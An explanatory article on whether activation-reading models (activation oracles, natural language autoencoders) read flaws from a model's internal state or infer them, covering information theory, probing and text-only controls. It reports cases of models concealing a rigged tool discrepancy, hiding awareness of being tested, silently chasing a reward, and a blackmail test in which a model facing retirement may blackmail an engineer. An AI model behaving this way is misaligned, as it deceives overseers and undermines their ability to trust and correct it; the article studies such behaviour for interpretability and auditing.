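# Do activation-reading models read a flaw or reason their way to it? Two accounts of verbalized internal states and the experiments that separate them

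## What do activation-reading models do, and what is in dispute?

An activation-reading model is a language model that takes another language model's internal numerical state as input and describes it in words. Researchers build these readers because a model's internal state can carry information that its written answer leaves out, such as a sign that the answer is wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used one kind of reader in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

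Suppose an activation-reading model correctly names a flaw in the model it describes. The flaw may already have been present in the internal state, in a form that a simple decoder could pick out, or the activation-reading model may have inferred it while writing, from clues in that state and its own knowledge. Both processes can produce the same description, word for word. The dispute is over which one happened, and the answer depends on some details of how language models compute.

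### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give a standard description of the transformer, the architecture behind these models. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and passes the vector through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from other token positions to the current one, and a small neural network, the MLP, then computes on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at layer l and position t the vector is a running sum:

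h(l, t) = embedding of token t + everything that layers 1 to l have added at position t

This running sum is called the residual stream. It is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. Other quantities inside a network are also called activations, but the readers discussed here take vectors from the residual stream. The model that produces the activations is called the target model.

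Attention moves information between positions, so an activation at the end of a paragraph can carry the paragraph's topic, its language or a number from its first line. In the models discussed here, attention doesn't draw on later tokens, so the activation at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

The model writes one token at a time. It converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The activations at the last token of the prompt therefore exist before the model has written anything, while those at the first token of the answer exist only after the model has chosen that token. Prompts for chat models end in a few control tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and researchers often take activations there. For example, *Current activation oracles are hard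 to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gave a reader only the activations of those control tokens in its arithmetic tests, to find out what the reader could recover before any part of the answer existed.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Pan and colleagues proposed the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues broadened the training and gave these models their current name. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and they train only the adapter. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the target, which is how the team generated activations during training.

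To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target on some text, say a film review, and saves the activations from one layer at a few token positions. The researcher then writes a second prompt for the oracle. It holds the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each saved vector (a plain question mark) and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the matching placeholder:

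h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖ scales the saved vector to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the length of the vector already in place, so the oracle receives only the direction of the target's activation. The oracle's remaining layers process the altered positions along with the question, and it then generates its answer token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. About 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and has to report, for instance, the tone in which the instruction told the assistant to speak. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, about things like sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle has to predict the text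 just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. (The paper's main text says the predicted text is 1 to 20 tokens long, while the appendix says 1 to 50.) The oracle gets activations instead of the text because recovering text it could see would be trivial. In the discussion under the forum version of *Activation Oracles*, a co-author described the activations as a bottleneck that makes an easy task artificially hard and therefore useful for training.

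None of these tasks measures how the oracle reached its answer. The correct answers come from the text or its labels, and a model with access to the system prompt wrote those for the system-prompt questions. An oracle that finds the concept "pirate" in the activations gets the same credit as one that recovers a few nautical words and infers that the assistant is playing a pirate.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to shift the training towards the target's own processing. They had another model split the target's written reasoning in two, then write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and injected them more strongly. The chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark rose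 from 0.244 to 0.435. They still call the gain in capability marginal, and the oracle still often produces false details. Their questions make copying from nearby text less useful, but an oracle could also score by guessing well where a line of reasoning is heading.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start from two further copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer, which is the activation-reading model, takes one activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor grades the verbalizer by trying to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

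Write h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the rebuilt vector. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

In each step the verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and the reconstructor rebuilds the vector from each. Reinforcement learning then makes the descriptions that led to small errors more probable, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to do better with the same texts. The authors report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

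FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstructor would have an FVE of 1. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30 percent of the error from always outputting the mean. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer produced nonsense, so the team first trained it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. The team had asked Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, but the verbalizer first learns from another model's guesses, made from the text. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

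Reconstruction ties the description to the vector more closely than question-answering does, since a statement earns reward only if it helps to rebuild the activation. But a conclusion that the verbalizer inferred can also help. If a vector carries two numbers that should agree but do not, the phrase "the result is wrong" may compactly convey both numbers to the reconstructor, whether or not the target had compared them. So a good reconstruction score does not show whether a particular statement came from the target or the verbalizer.

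### Three kinds of flaw

"Flaw" covers three situations, and they differ in where the evidence for the flaw lies.

The target model may be making an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe "answer thrashing", in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations kept arriving at 24. A capable activation-reading model that recovered the problem from the activations could redo the calculation.

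The target's input may contain a defect. In another of their cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The defect is in the text itself, so anyone who can recover both numbers can find it.

Training may instead have put a fault into the target's weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give risky financial advice, then ran them on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They gave the oracle the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, and its answers pointed to finance. The prompt doesn't mention money, so the oracle could not have produced these answers just by recovering the prompt, though other shortcuts may exist when the fault is this narrow.

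### Two clocks

The target's computation and the reader's computation run one after the other, and each has its own "before" and "after".

| Event | On the target's clock | On the reader's clock |
|---|---|---|
| The target processes its prompt | before output | not yet started |
| The target writes its answer | during output | not yet started |
| The reader receives the saved activations | stopped | before output |
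| The reader writes its description | stopped | during output |

The phrase "the flaw was there before the output" can therefore mean that the activations contained the flaw before the target wrote its first token, or only that they contained it before the reader wrote its description. Activations taken from the middle of the target's answer can support only the second claim. The extraction point, meaning the layer and token positions from which a researcher takes activations, determines when they occur in the target's processing, but they always come before the reader's description.

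In the rigged-tool example, the NLA's descriptions referred to deception and to an incorrect answer at the token where Opus misreported the result, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Opus registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion assumes that the descriptions report something already in the activation. If the verbalizer instead inferred the mismatch itself, it would have been best placed to do so at a token where one vector held both 491 and a trace of 492, and the answer token is an obvious candidate. The timing would then show when enough clues were present in one vector, not when Opus registered a conflict. A separate analysis of Opus's internal computation, using attribution graphs, found that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and drew on both that number and the tool's result when it answered, which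 is consistent with both accounts.

When a model reports on itself, the model that produced the original activations also writes the report. If Opus is asked after its answer whether anything was wrong with the tool's result, it processes the question, goes back over the whole conversation through attention and computes new activations with every token of its reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer an NLA to a follow-up question for learning whether a model suspected a test while it was answering, because the question lets the model combine cues that it had not combined at the time. They add that a follow-up also relies on the model to answer honestly. Their verbalizer gets only a single activation, and they speculate that this leaves it "structurally less able to make additional inferences", but they also warn that it "could in principle perform inference beyond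 what the activation encodes". Both remarks are reasonable, since one vector holds much less than a full conversation, but the verbalizer is a complete language model with several hundred tokens in which to elaborate on it.

### The read-time and reason-time accounts

The literature has no settled names for the two explanations. *Read-time* and *reason-time* are labels of convenience, and both refer to the reader's clock.

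On the read-time account, the activations the reader received already represented the flaw in a form that a simple decoder could extract, and the reader translated it into words. On the reason-time account, the activations did not represent the flaw in that form, and the reader inferred it while generating the description, using other information in the activations or its own knowledge. The read-time account therefore needs a separate criterion that defines how simple the decoder must be.

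Anthropic described the problem early on in its blog post on activation oracles. A target model might detect various properties of a user without concluding from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics could draw that conclusion itself, and would then report a belief that the target never formed. The post says that oracles "might be too expressive" for this reason. Linear probes, small classifiers that apply one weighted sum to an activation, are much less able to do this.

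*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. In the paper's example, the target processes a text about a person named Alice, and the reader has to name her country of origin. The reader may find the country in the activations because the target knew it, or it may recover only the words of the input and supply the country from its own knowledge of Alice. Recovering the input or nearby text and answering from that is called text inversion, and Jakkli and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues share the worry about it. The conference version of the Jakkli study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, identifies a related confound, that the oracle is itself a capable language model.

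These distinctions overlap but are not the same. In the Irish example, the target's activations hold more than the input text because they include properties the target has inferred, but the reader draws the conclusion. A target can also represent a defect that is plain in the input, so a description of that defect is read-time without being privileged. A text-only comparison alone can therefore miss either kind of case.

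*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) represents an oracle's answer y as a draw from a distribution O(y | q, H), where q is the question, H the activations and O the trained oracle with all its weights. The information behind a correct answer can come from any or all of the three. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the target took the user for a Russian speaker can guess yes from the question alone. An NLA gets the same neutral prompt every time, so it has no such hint, but its weights still contain all of a language model's knowledge.

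The reader's inference may not appear in its text, because its layers process the injected vectors before its first word and can combine clues there. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an oracle receives an activation and is asked whether the target believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers compare the scores the oracle assigns to those two words as its next token, averaging over both orders of the options to cancel a bias towards the option listed second. This rules out a long chain of written inference, but the oracle could still make the same inference within a single pass through its layers.

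What an auditor can conclude from a correct description depends on whether the verbalizer read it off the activations or inferred it. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and on less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations from users who had opted in. If the verbalizer read those signs off the activations, Claude represented the situation as a test on about a quarter of these problems without mentioning it. But the verbalizer may instead have recognised the style of a benchmark problem and drawn the conclusion itself, in which case the 26 percent measures how recognisable the benchmark is to a copy of Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their grading to exclude descriptions that merely mention a task's format, but the percentage alone is still consistent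 with both interpretations. They support the first with experiments that make test prompts more realistic or alter the activations directly.

The same goes for flaws. An auditor who learns that a model gave a false report wants to know whether the model had registered the falsehood, because an unnoticed mistake and a concealed one need different remedies. Only a read-time description is direct evidence that the target represented the flaw. A reason-time description can still be correct and useful, like a second reviewer's comments on code, but it describes the target's situation without showing how the target interpreted it.

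A reader's failure to mention a flaw is also weak evidence that the target did not represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* separates the presence of a concept in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and an oracle may lack that ability even when the target represents the concept clearly.

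## What separates reading a flaw from working it out?

A forum comment on activation oracles illustrates the difference between reading a flaw and working it out with an Anthropic safety test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use. In the test, the target model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair, and researchers measure whether it blackmails him. They can run the test normally or steer the target by adding a vector to its activations, in this case to suppress its awareness of being tested.

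Suppose an oracle reports, in both the normal run and the steered run, that the target takes the scenario for an evaluation. The commenter imagines that the activations of the normal run contain three features, or representations of concepts, which are "fictional company", "blackmail opportunity" and "this is an eval". Steering removes "this is an eval", and the oracle deduces it from the other two. The oracle therefore detects a feature that the target represents in the normal run, but has to infer it in the steered run because the target no longer represents it.

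The commenter also points out that steering may suppress only a feature for *saying* that the scenario is an evaluation. The target would then still recognise the test without mentioning it, and the oracle's report on the steered run would be right about the target. To tell these possibilities apart, we need a definition of "contains" under which an activation can contain the clues without containing the conclusion.

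### Why the amount of information cannot decide

Information theory seems the natural place to look for such a definition. Let F be the flaw, with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Let x be all the text the target has processed up to the extraction point, including any tokens it wrote itself, and let h be the activation. The conditional mutual information is

I(F; h | x) = H(F | x) − H(F | x, h)

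where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the amount by which h reduces the uncertainty about F for someone who already has the text.

For a model with fixed weights, this amount is always zero. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also notes, so anyone with the text and the model can compute h. Therefore h adds no information to x, and H(F | x, h) equals H(F | x). This holds for every flaw, including one that the target represents as plainly as possible. It also holds for an error that the target will make later through an unlucky random choice of token, because h contains no information about that choice that x lacks.

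The activation doesn't lose information about the prompt either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Two prompts can share an activation only at exceptional weight settings, which random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. The team also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. Their algorithm recovers a prompt one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one's activation matches. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the activations of GPT-2 Small without an error. But it needs the activations at every position, and the team leaves efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future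 work.

Together, the two results mean that I(F; h) = I(F; x), so the activation and the text contain the same information about any flaw. If the target has read "17 × 23 = 401", its activation contains the information that the equation is wrong, even if the target has never learned to multiply. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had already concluded that a model's representation of a sentence holds as much information about the sentence's grammatical properties as the sentence itself does.

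When the weights vary, activations can carry information about a flaw that the text doesn't. Suppose researchers train half of a set of models to give risky financial advice, send all of them the same request for a joke, and let F be the half a model belongs to. The text x contains no information about F, so H(F | x) is 1 bit. If the activations h determine F completely, H(F | x, h) is 0 and the conditional information is 1 bit. Steering has the same effect because the activations then depend on the added vector as well as the text. Experiments that hold the words constant and change the internal state can therefore show that a reader depends on more than the words. They don't automatically show that it read the flaw itself, because an oracle might find traces of financial vocabulary in the activations and infer the bad advice from them.

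### Information that a limited decoder can use

Since the text and the activation hold the same information, reading a flaw and working it out must differ in how much computation it takes to extract the flaw. Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for this because it is defined for an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

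Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a set V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f takes an input and returns a probability for every possible value of F. The remaining uncertainty is what the best permitted decoder leaves:

H_V(F | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](F) that any f in V achieves

Usable information, which they call V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with a decoder that receives no input:

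I_V(h → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | h)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ widely, and computation can increase usable information, as decrypting the messages does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate information theory because the computation makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

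The rigged-tool case, where the tool returned 492 and Opus calculated 491, illustrates the difference between reading a flaw and working it out. The attribution graph that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed contains a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output and one for "ends in 91" from Opus's earlier calculation. We can reduce this to two bits, where a is 0 if the target's own answer ends in 1 and 1 if it ends in 2, and b records the same for the tool's answer. We assume that h stores each bit along its own direction and that all four combinations are equally common. The flaw is a mismatch, so F = 1 when a and b differ.

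A linear decoder computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts a mismatch when the score is positive. To be right every time it would have to satisfy

- for the two mismatches: w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0
- for the two matches: c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the two conditions for mismatches gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the two for matches gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, so no choice of weights meets all four conditions. If the decoder produces probabilities by logistic regression, the standard linear method, it does best by answering 50 percent every time. The linear usable information about the mismatch is therefore 0 bits, although the Shannon information is 1 bit. If the target compares the numbers and stores the result along a third direction, the linear usable information rises to 1 bit and the Shannon information doesn't change.

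The read-time account claims that something like this third direction exists. Finding directions for both numbers isn't enough to show that, because a target can hold 491 and 492 without having compared them. A test also has to vary both numbers. If the correct answer in every test item ends in 1, a linear decoder can score perfectly from the tool's answer alone.

Usable information is an average over many examples, but an auditor often has to judge a single description. The auditor can instead use the pointwise version, log₂ f[h](F) − log₂ f₀(F), where f is the best decoder with access to h and f₀ is the best decoder without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this value can be negative, which means the decoder would have done better to ignore the input.

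### What the target adds to the text

A high value of I_V(h → F) shows that the flaw is easy to decode from the activation, but it may be just as easy to decode from the words. To measure what the target's processing contributes, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, add a baseline B, such as the embeddings of the words before any layer has processed them:

I_V(h → F | B) = H_V(F | B) − H_V(F | B, h)

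The estimate uses two probes. One receives the baseline and a vector of zeros, and the other receives the baseline and the activation. The difference in their performance is the usable information that the activation adds.

A simpler method would train one probe on h and another on B and compare their scores. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can mislead, because an activation might hold only the part of a property that the baseline lacks. It would then score worse than the baseline despite adding information. In their tests on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the simple comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. For the second layer of another model, ELMo, conditional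 probing raised the estimate from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

What a positive result for a flaw means depends on the baseline. Word embeddings are a weak baseline, because a target can beat them just by using attention to combine two distant words. The activations of a comparable language model that has read the same text are a much stronger baseline, because a result above zero then means that the target has made the flaw easier to decode than the other model did. If the input states the flaw outright, the conditional measure can be near zero even when the reader did read the flaw from the activation, because the baseline makes the flaw just as easy to decode.

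### Three places where the flaw can first appear

Suppose the target has written "17 × 23 = 401", when the product is 391, and the reader's description calls the result wrong. We can use a fixed set V of simple decoders to test whether the flaw first becomes decodable in the target's activation, in the reader's activations just before it writes its first word, or in the reader's activations after it has written part of the description.

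| Where the flaw first becomes decodable | What happens in the example | Account |
|---|---|---|
| The target's activation | The activation has a direction for "this result is wrong", and the reader puts it into words | read-time |
| The reader's activations before its first word | The activation encodes 17, 23 and 401; the reader's layers find the product and compare it, and its first word is "wrong" | intermediate |
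| The reader's activations after several words | The reader writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, adds them to get 391, and only then calls 401 wrong | reason-time |

An activation that encodes 17 and 23 may also encode their product, 391. If a simple decoder finds 391, the target has probably done the multiplication, which makes the read-time account more plausible. But the flaw is the disagreement between 391 and 401, and as the two-bit example showed, that disagreement can be hard to decode even when both numbers are easy to decode. If 391 is missing, a reader that is a copy of the target can often compute it. This makes it hard to tell, in arithmetic, which values a reader finds and which it computes.

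The intermediate case needs its own name in the results because it covers two different processes. The reader may have inferred the flaw from clues during a single pass through its layers, or the target may have represented the flaw in a nonlinear form that the simple decoder missed and the reader's layers recovered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count access to such nonlinear information as a possible advantage of NLAs over linear probes. The reader's answer doesn't show which process occurred, even when it is limited to one word.

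Researchers usually take activations from a middle layer, so the target may only detect the flaw a few layers later. A reader made from a copy of the target may then find the flaw by carrying out much the same computation, even though the flaw was absent from h. Decoding from the target's later layers would show whether the target detects the flaw there.

The activation may contain a clear direction for the flaw that the reader doesn't use because it redoes the multiplication instead, so being able to decode the flaw isn't enough to show that the reader read it from the activation. To show that the reader relied on that direction, researchers have to alter it and check whether the description changes.

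Li and colleagues provide a clear case of recomputation. They trained a reader on biographies of invented people and gave it activations from a target, a Llama 3 model that had not been trained on the biographies. When the target processed a person's name, the reader had to state that person's attributes, such as a favourite food or a country of origin. The target had no information about these attributes, so Li and colleagues argue that a reader that only translated activations should have scored zero. A reader trained on LatentQA questions scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, because the reader's training data contained at most ten possible answers for each attribute. But its average across the six attributes was 27 percent, compared with 24 percent when the target had also been trained on the biographies, so the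 target's knowledge made no visible difference. Most likely, the reader recovered the name, or something close to it, from the activations and retrieved the attributes from its own training. Its answers could be up to 20 tokens long, so we can't tell from the scores whether it retrieved the attribute before its first word or while writing.

### Is the line arbitrary?

The definition depends on which decoders V contains, so a critic may conclude that it cannot distinguish reading a flaw from working it out. In the two-bit example, a linear decoder cannot detect the mismatch, but a neural network with one small hidden layer easily can. Enlarging V never makes a flaw harder to decode, and if the decoder were a whole language model, the reader's own inferences would count as contents of the activation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* calls usable information "observer-relative", and the critic can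 fairly ask why anyone should prefer one observer to another.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* drops the restriction on probe complexity and recommends the best-performing probe, because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. *Pareto Probing* (2020) objects that a probe chosen only for performance tells us about the sentence but not the representation, and favours weighing accuracy against complexity. This objection seems decisive for flaws, because the best possible decoder could recover the text from the activation and check it for errors itself, so its success would not show whether the target model had noticed any.

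*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) adds experimental evidence by testing causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, then change the activations and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. With sufficiently complex maps, the match was nearly perfect in every network tested, including networks that could not do the task. Linear maps came that close only in the fully trained network. A method that finds the algorithm in a network that can't perform it would also find flaws that the target model had not represented.

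Some restriction on V is therefore necessary, and the practical solution is to state it in advance. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and they advise choosing it for reasons outside the experiment. The boundary between reading a flaw and working it out still depends on the decoder, but choosing V this way keeps it from being arbitrary. An experiment can refute the claim that a linear decoder at layer 20 identifies wrong products it was not trained on, but not the claim that the flaw is somewhere in the activations, because they always contain the text's information. Simple decoders also have a statistical advantage, because the bound on estimation error that Xu and colleagues derive is tighter for a less complex V, given the same number of examples. Researchers can report results for several classes, from linear decoders to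 networks nearly as large as the reader. Finding a flaw with the simplest class is good evidence for the read-time account, but finding it only with decoders close to the reader's size is hardly evidence at all.

Another reason to begin with linear decoders is that they roughly test what the target itself could easily use. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so a weighted sum of activations can measure how strongly a concept is present. The target's attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, after a rescaling step, so a flaw stored along a direction is immediately available to the next layer.

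It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. The forum commenter notes that it would roughly imply that a model stores any information it is using linearly, so a simple steering vector could stop Opus from acting on the knowledge that it is in a test, but adds that nobody knows whether this is true. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence that models also use representations too complex for the hypothesis, so the target may still represent a flaw that a linear decoder fails to find. The paper also shows that linear methods can succeed for the wrong reason, because linear alignment maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. Positive and negative results from linear methods are both evidence, but both need controls.

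### What the target represents and what it uses

A flaw can be decodable from the target's activations without affecting its behaviour. For example, the target's layers may produce a direction for "wrong result" that no later layer uses. The read-time account allows this, because it requires only that the activation represents the flaw and that the reader reports it. To find out whether the target *acted* on the flaw, an auditor needs to change the representation and see whether the target's behaviour changes.

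Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's descriptions to steer Opus 4.6 in a toy setting. A system prompt told Opus that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Opus usually gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in those descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and took the difference. They averaged this difference over five descriptions and added it to Opus's activations at a single token of the system prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. The edit did not name odd numbers as the desired output, so the vector probably changed something that Opus used in choosing its answer.

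This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, but small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the team could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model. The edit also tested the average effect of a description's wording about reward, and the rest of each description may still have included things the verbalizer had inferred.

The rigged-tool case shows why we need separate evidence that a model uses the information a decoder finds. According to the attribution graph, Opus attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's, which is enough to explain why it reported 491. Even if a linear decoder found a clear "these numbers disagree" direction at the same token, Opus could have given the same reply without using it.

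## What do text-only controls show?

An activation contains the same information as the text the target has processed, so a capable enough model could find any flaw that shows in the text just by reading it. Text-only controls measure how well real models do this. A model answers the same questions as the reader but without the target's activations, and researchers compare the two scores.

Suppose the target has written "17 × 23 = 401" and a reader correctly calls the result wrong. Researchers can test that description with five controls, which differ in what they give the answering model. (The name "text-only" is loose, since two of them still use activations.)

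| Control | What the model receives | What it means if the model still calls the result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole passage, including "17 × 23 = 401" | Checking the text is enough to find the flaw |
| Text at the extraction point | Only the words whose activations the reader received, such as "401" | The local wording gives the flaw away |
| No activations | The question alone | The question, or the usual answer to it, gives the flaw away |
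| Another item's activations | The question, with activations from a correct calculation | The reader calls results wrong whatever it receives |
| Rebuilt text | Text that another model has reconstructed from the activations | The activations preserve enough of the text to check it |

### Answering from the text

Li and colleagues applied the full-text control to a benchmark that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers. The target processes a short text about a subject, such as a New Zealand coin. The reader must then complete a phrase like "The official currency of x", with the target's activations in place of x. The benchmark covers six relations, including a country's currency and a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in its first 20 tokens.

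The trained reader is a copy of the target, fine-tuned on LatentQA questions, and it receives the activations of every token at one layer. The control is the same model without the fine-tuning, and it receives the text and the phrase. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reader and the control both averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the reader averaged 0.61 and the control 0.68. Li and colleagues also tested Patchscopes, an older method that inserts a single activation into an unmodified copy of the model. It averaged 0.38 with Llama and 0.27 with Ministral.

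Li and colleagues argue that a reader with privileged information should have beaten a control built on the same model. Neither reader did on average, so they conclude that the benchmark doesn't require such information. That conclusion is sound, but the result is little evidence of how the reader found its answers. The control runs the target's network on the target's text, so it can recompute most of what the target computed. If the target had worked out that New Zealand uses the dollar, the control could too, and the scores would be equal even if the reader had read "dollar" from the activations.

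A fair text-only control gets all the text up to the extraction point and nothing after it, because later text may contain a correction, such as "wait, that should be 391", that the activation reader had no access to. A control that gets only the words at the extraction point is much weaker. In the rigged-tool case, the tokens of Opus's answer, "491", don't show that the tool returned 492, but their activations can contain information about it. A reader that beats this weaker control has used information from earlier in the conversation, but that information could just be the earlier words.

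### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The reader never sees the text, but if it ties with the full-text control, it may have recovered the text from the activations. This is possible in principle, but the reader would have to do it in a single pass. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this kind of text inversion the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language.

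To test how much text a model can recover from activations, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct each passage from its activations at layer 15. They tested it on the benchmark texts, which it had not seen in training. With the activations of every token, its reconstructions scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. With only the last token's activation, the same kind of model scored 6, and T5-Base, an older and smaller model with a different architecture, scored 13. T5-Base turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure and date but changes the stadium's name.

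The team then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama 3 model and asked the benchmark questions. With text rebuilt from all the activations, the scores were almost the same as with the original text:

| What the answer names | Original text | Trained reader | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
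| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A reader that receives all the activations therefore has access to practically the whole text. Text inversion followed by ordinary question answering would be enough to explain its average score, though this doesn't prove that the reader reconstructs the text internally.

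The reader does lead on both questions about athletes. Its scores in the table are averages over 15 layers, but it still leads when it uses only layer 15, the layer the team used to rebuild the text. It scores 0.68 for positions and 0.83 for sports at that layer, although Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins under these matched conditions. The lead may come from the format of the answers. An ordinary chat model often writes a long introduction and can use up its 20 tokens before answering, while the reader learned in training to answer briefly.

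The evidence was weaker for single activations. Text rebuilt by T5-Base from one activation did at least as well as Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but far worse on athletes and stars. For constellations it scored 0.05 against 0.28. Patchscopes had an advantage because it inserts the activation into each of the model's 32 layers and counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. When the team restricted it to one layer, the rebuilt text scored higher on every relation except constellations. But the rebuilt text had a BLEU score of 13, so one could still argue that a single activation preserves too little text for inversion to explain much.

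*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened that argument. Its system also starts from a single activation, taken at the last token of a text of up to 64 tokens. One model, the inverter, writes a reconstruction without seeing any question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then uses only the reconstruction to answer one question about the text's gist and another about a detail.

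They first trained the inverter to reproduce the text word for word, then trained it to prefer more useful reconstructions. For each activation, the inverter wrote eight candidates, and each received a reward

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

Here G and D measure how well Qwen3-32B could answer the gist and detail questions from the candidate, and A measures how well the candidate's names and numbers match those of the original. The team trained the inverter on pairs of candidates to make the higher-scoring one in each pair more probable.

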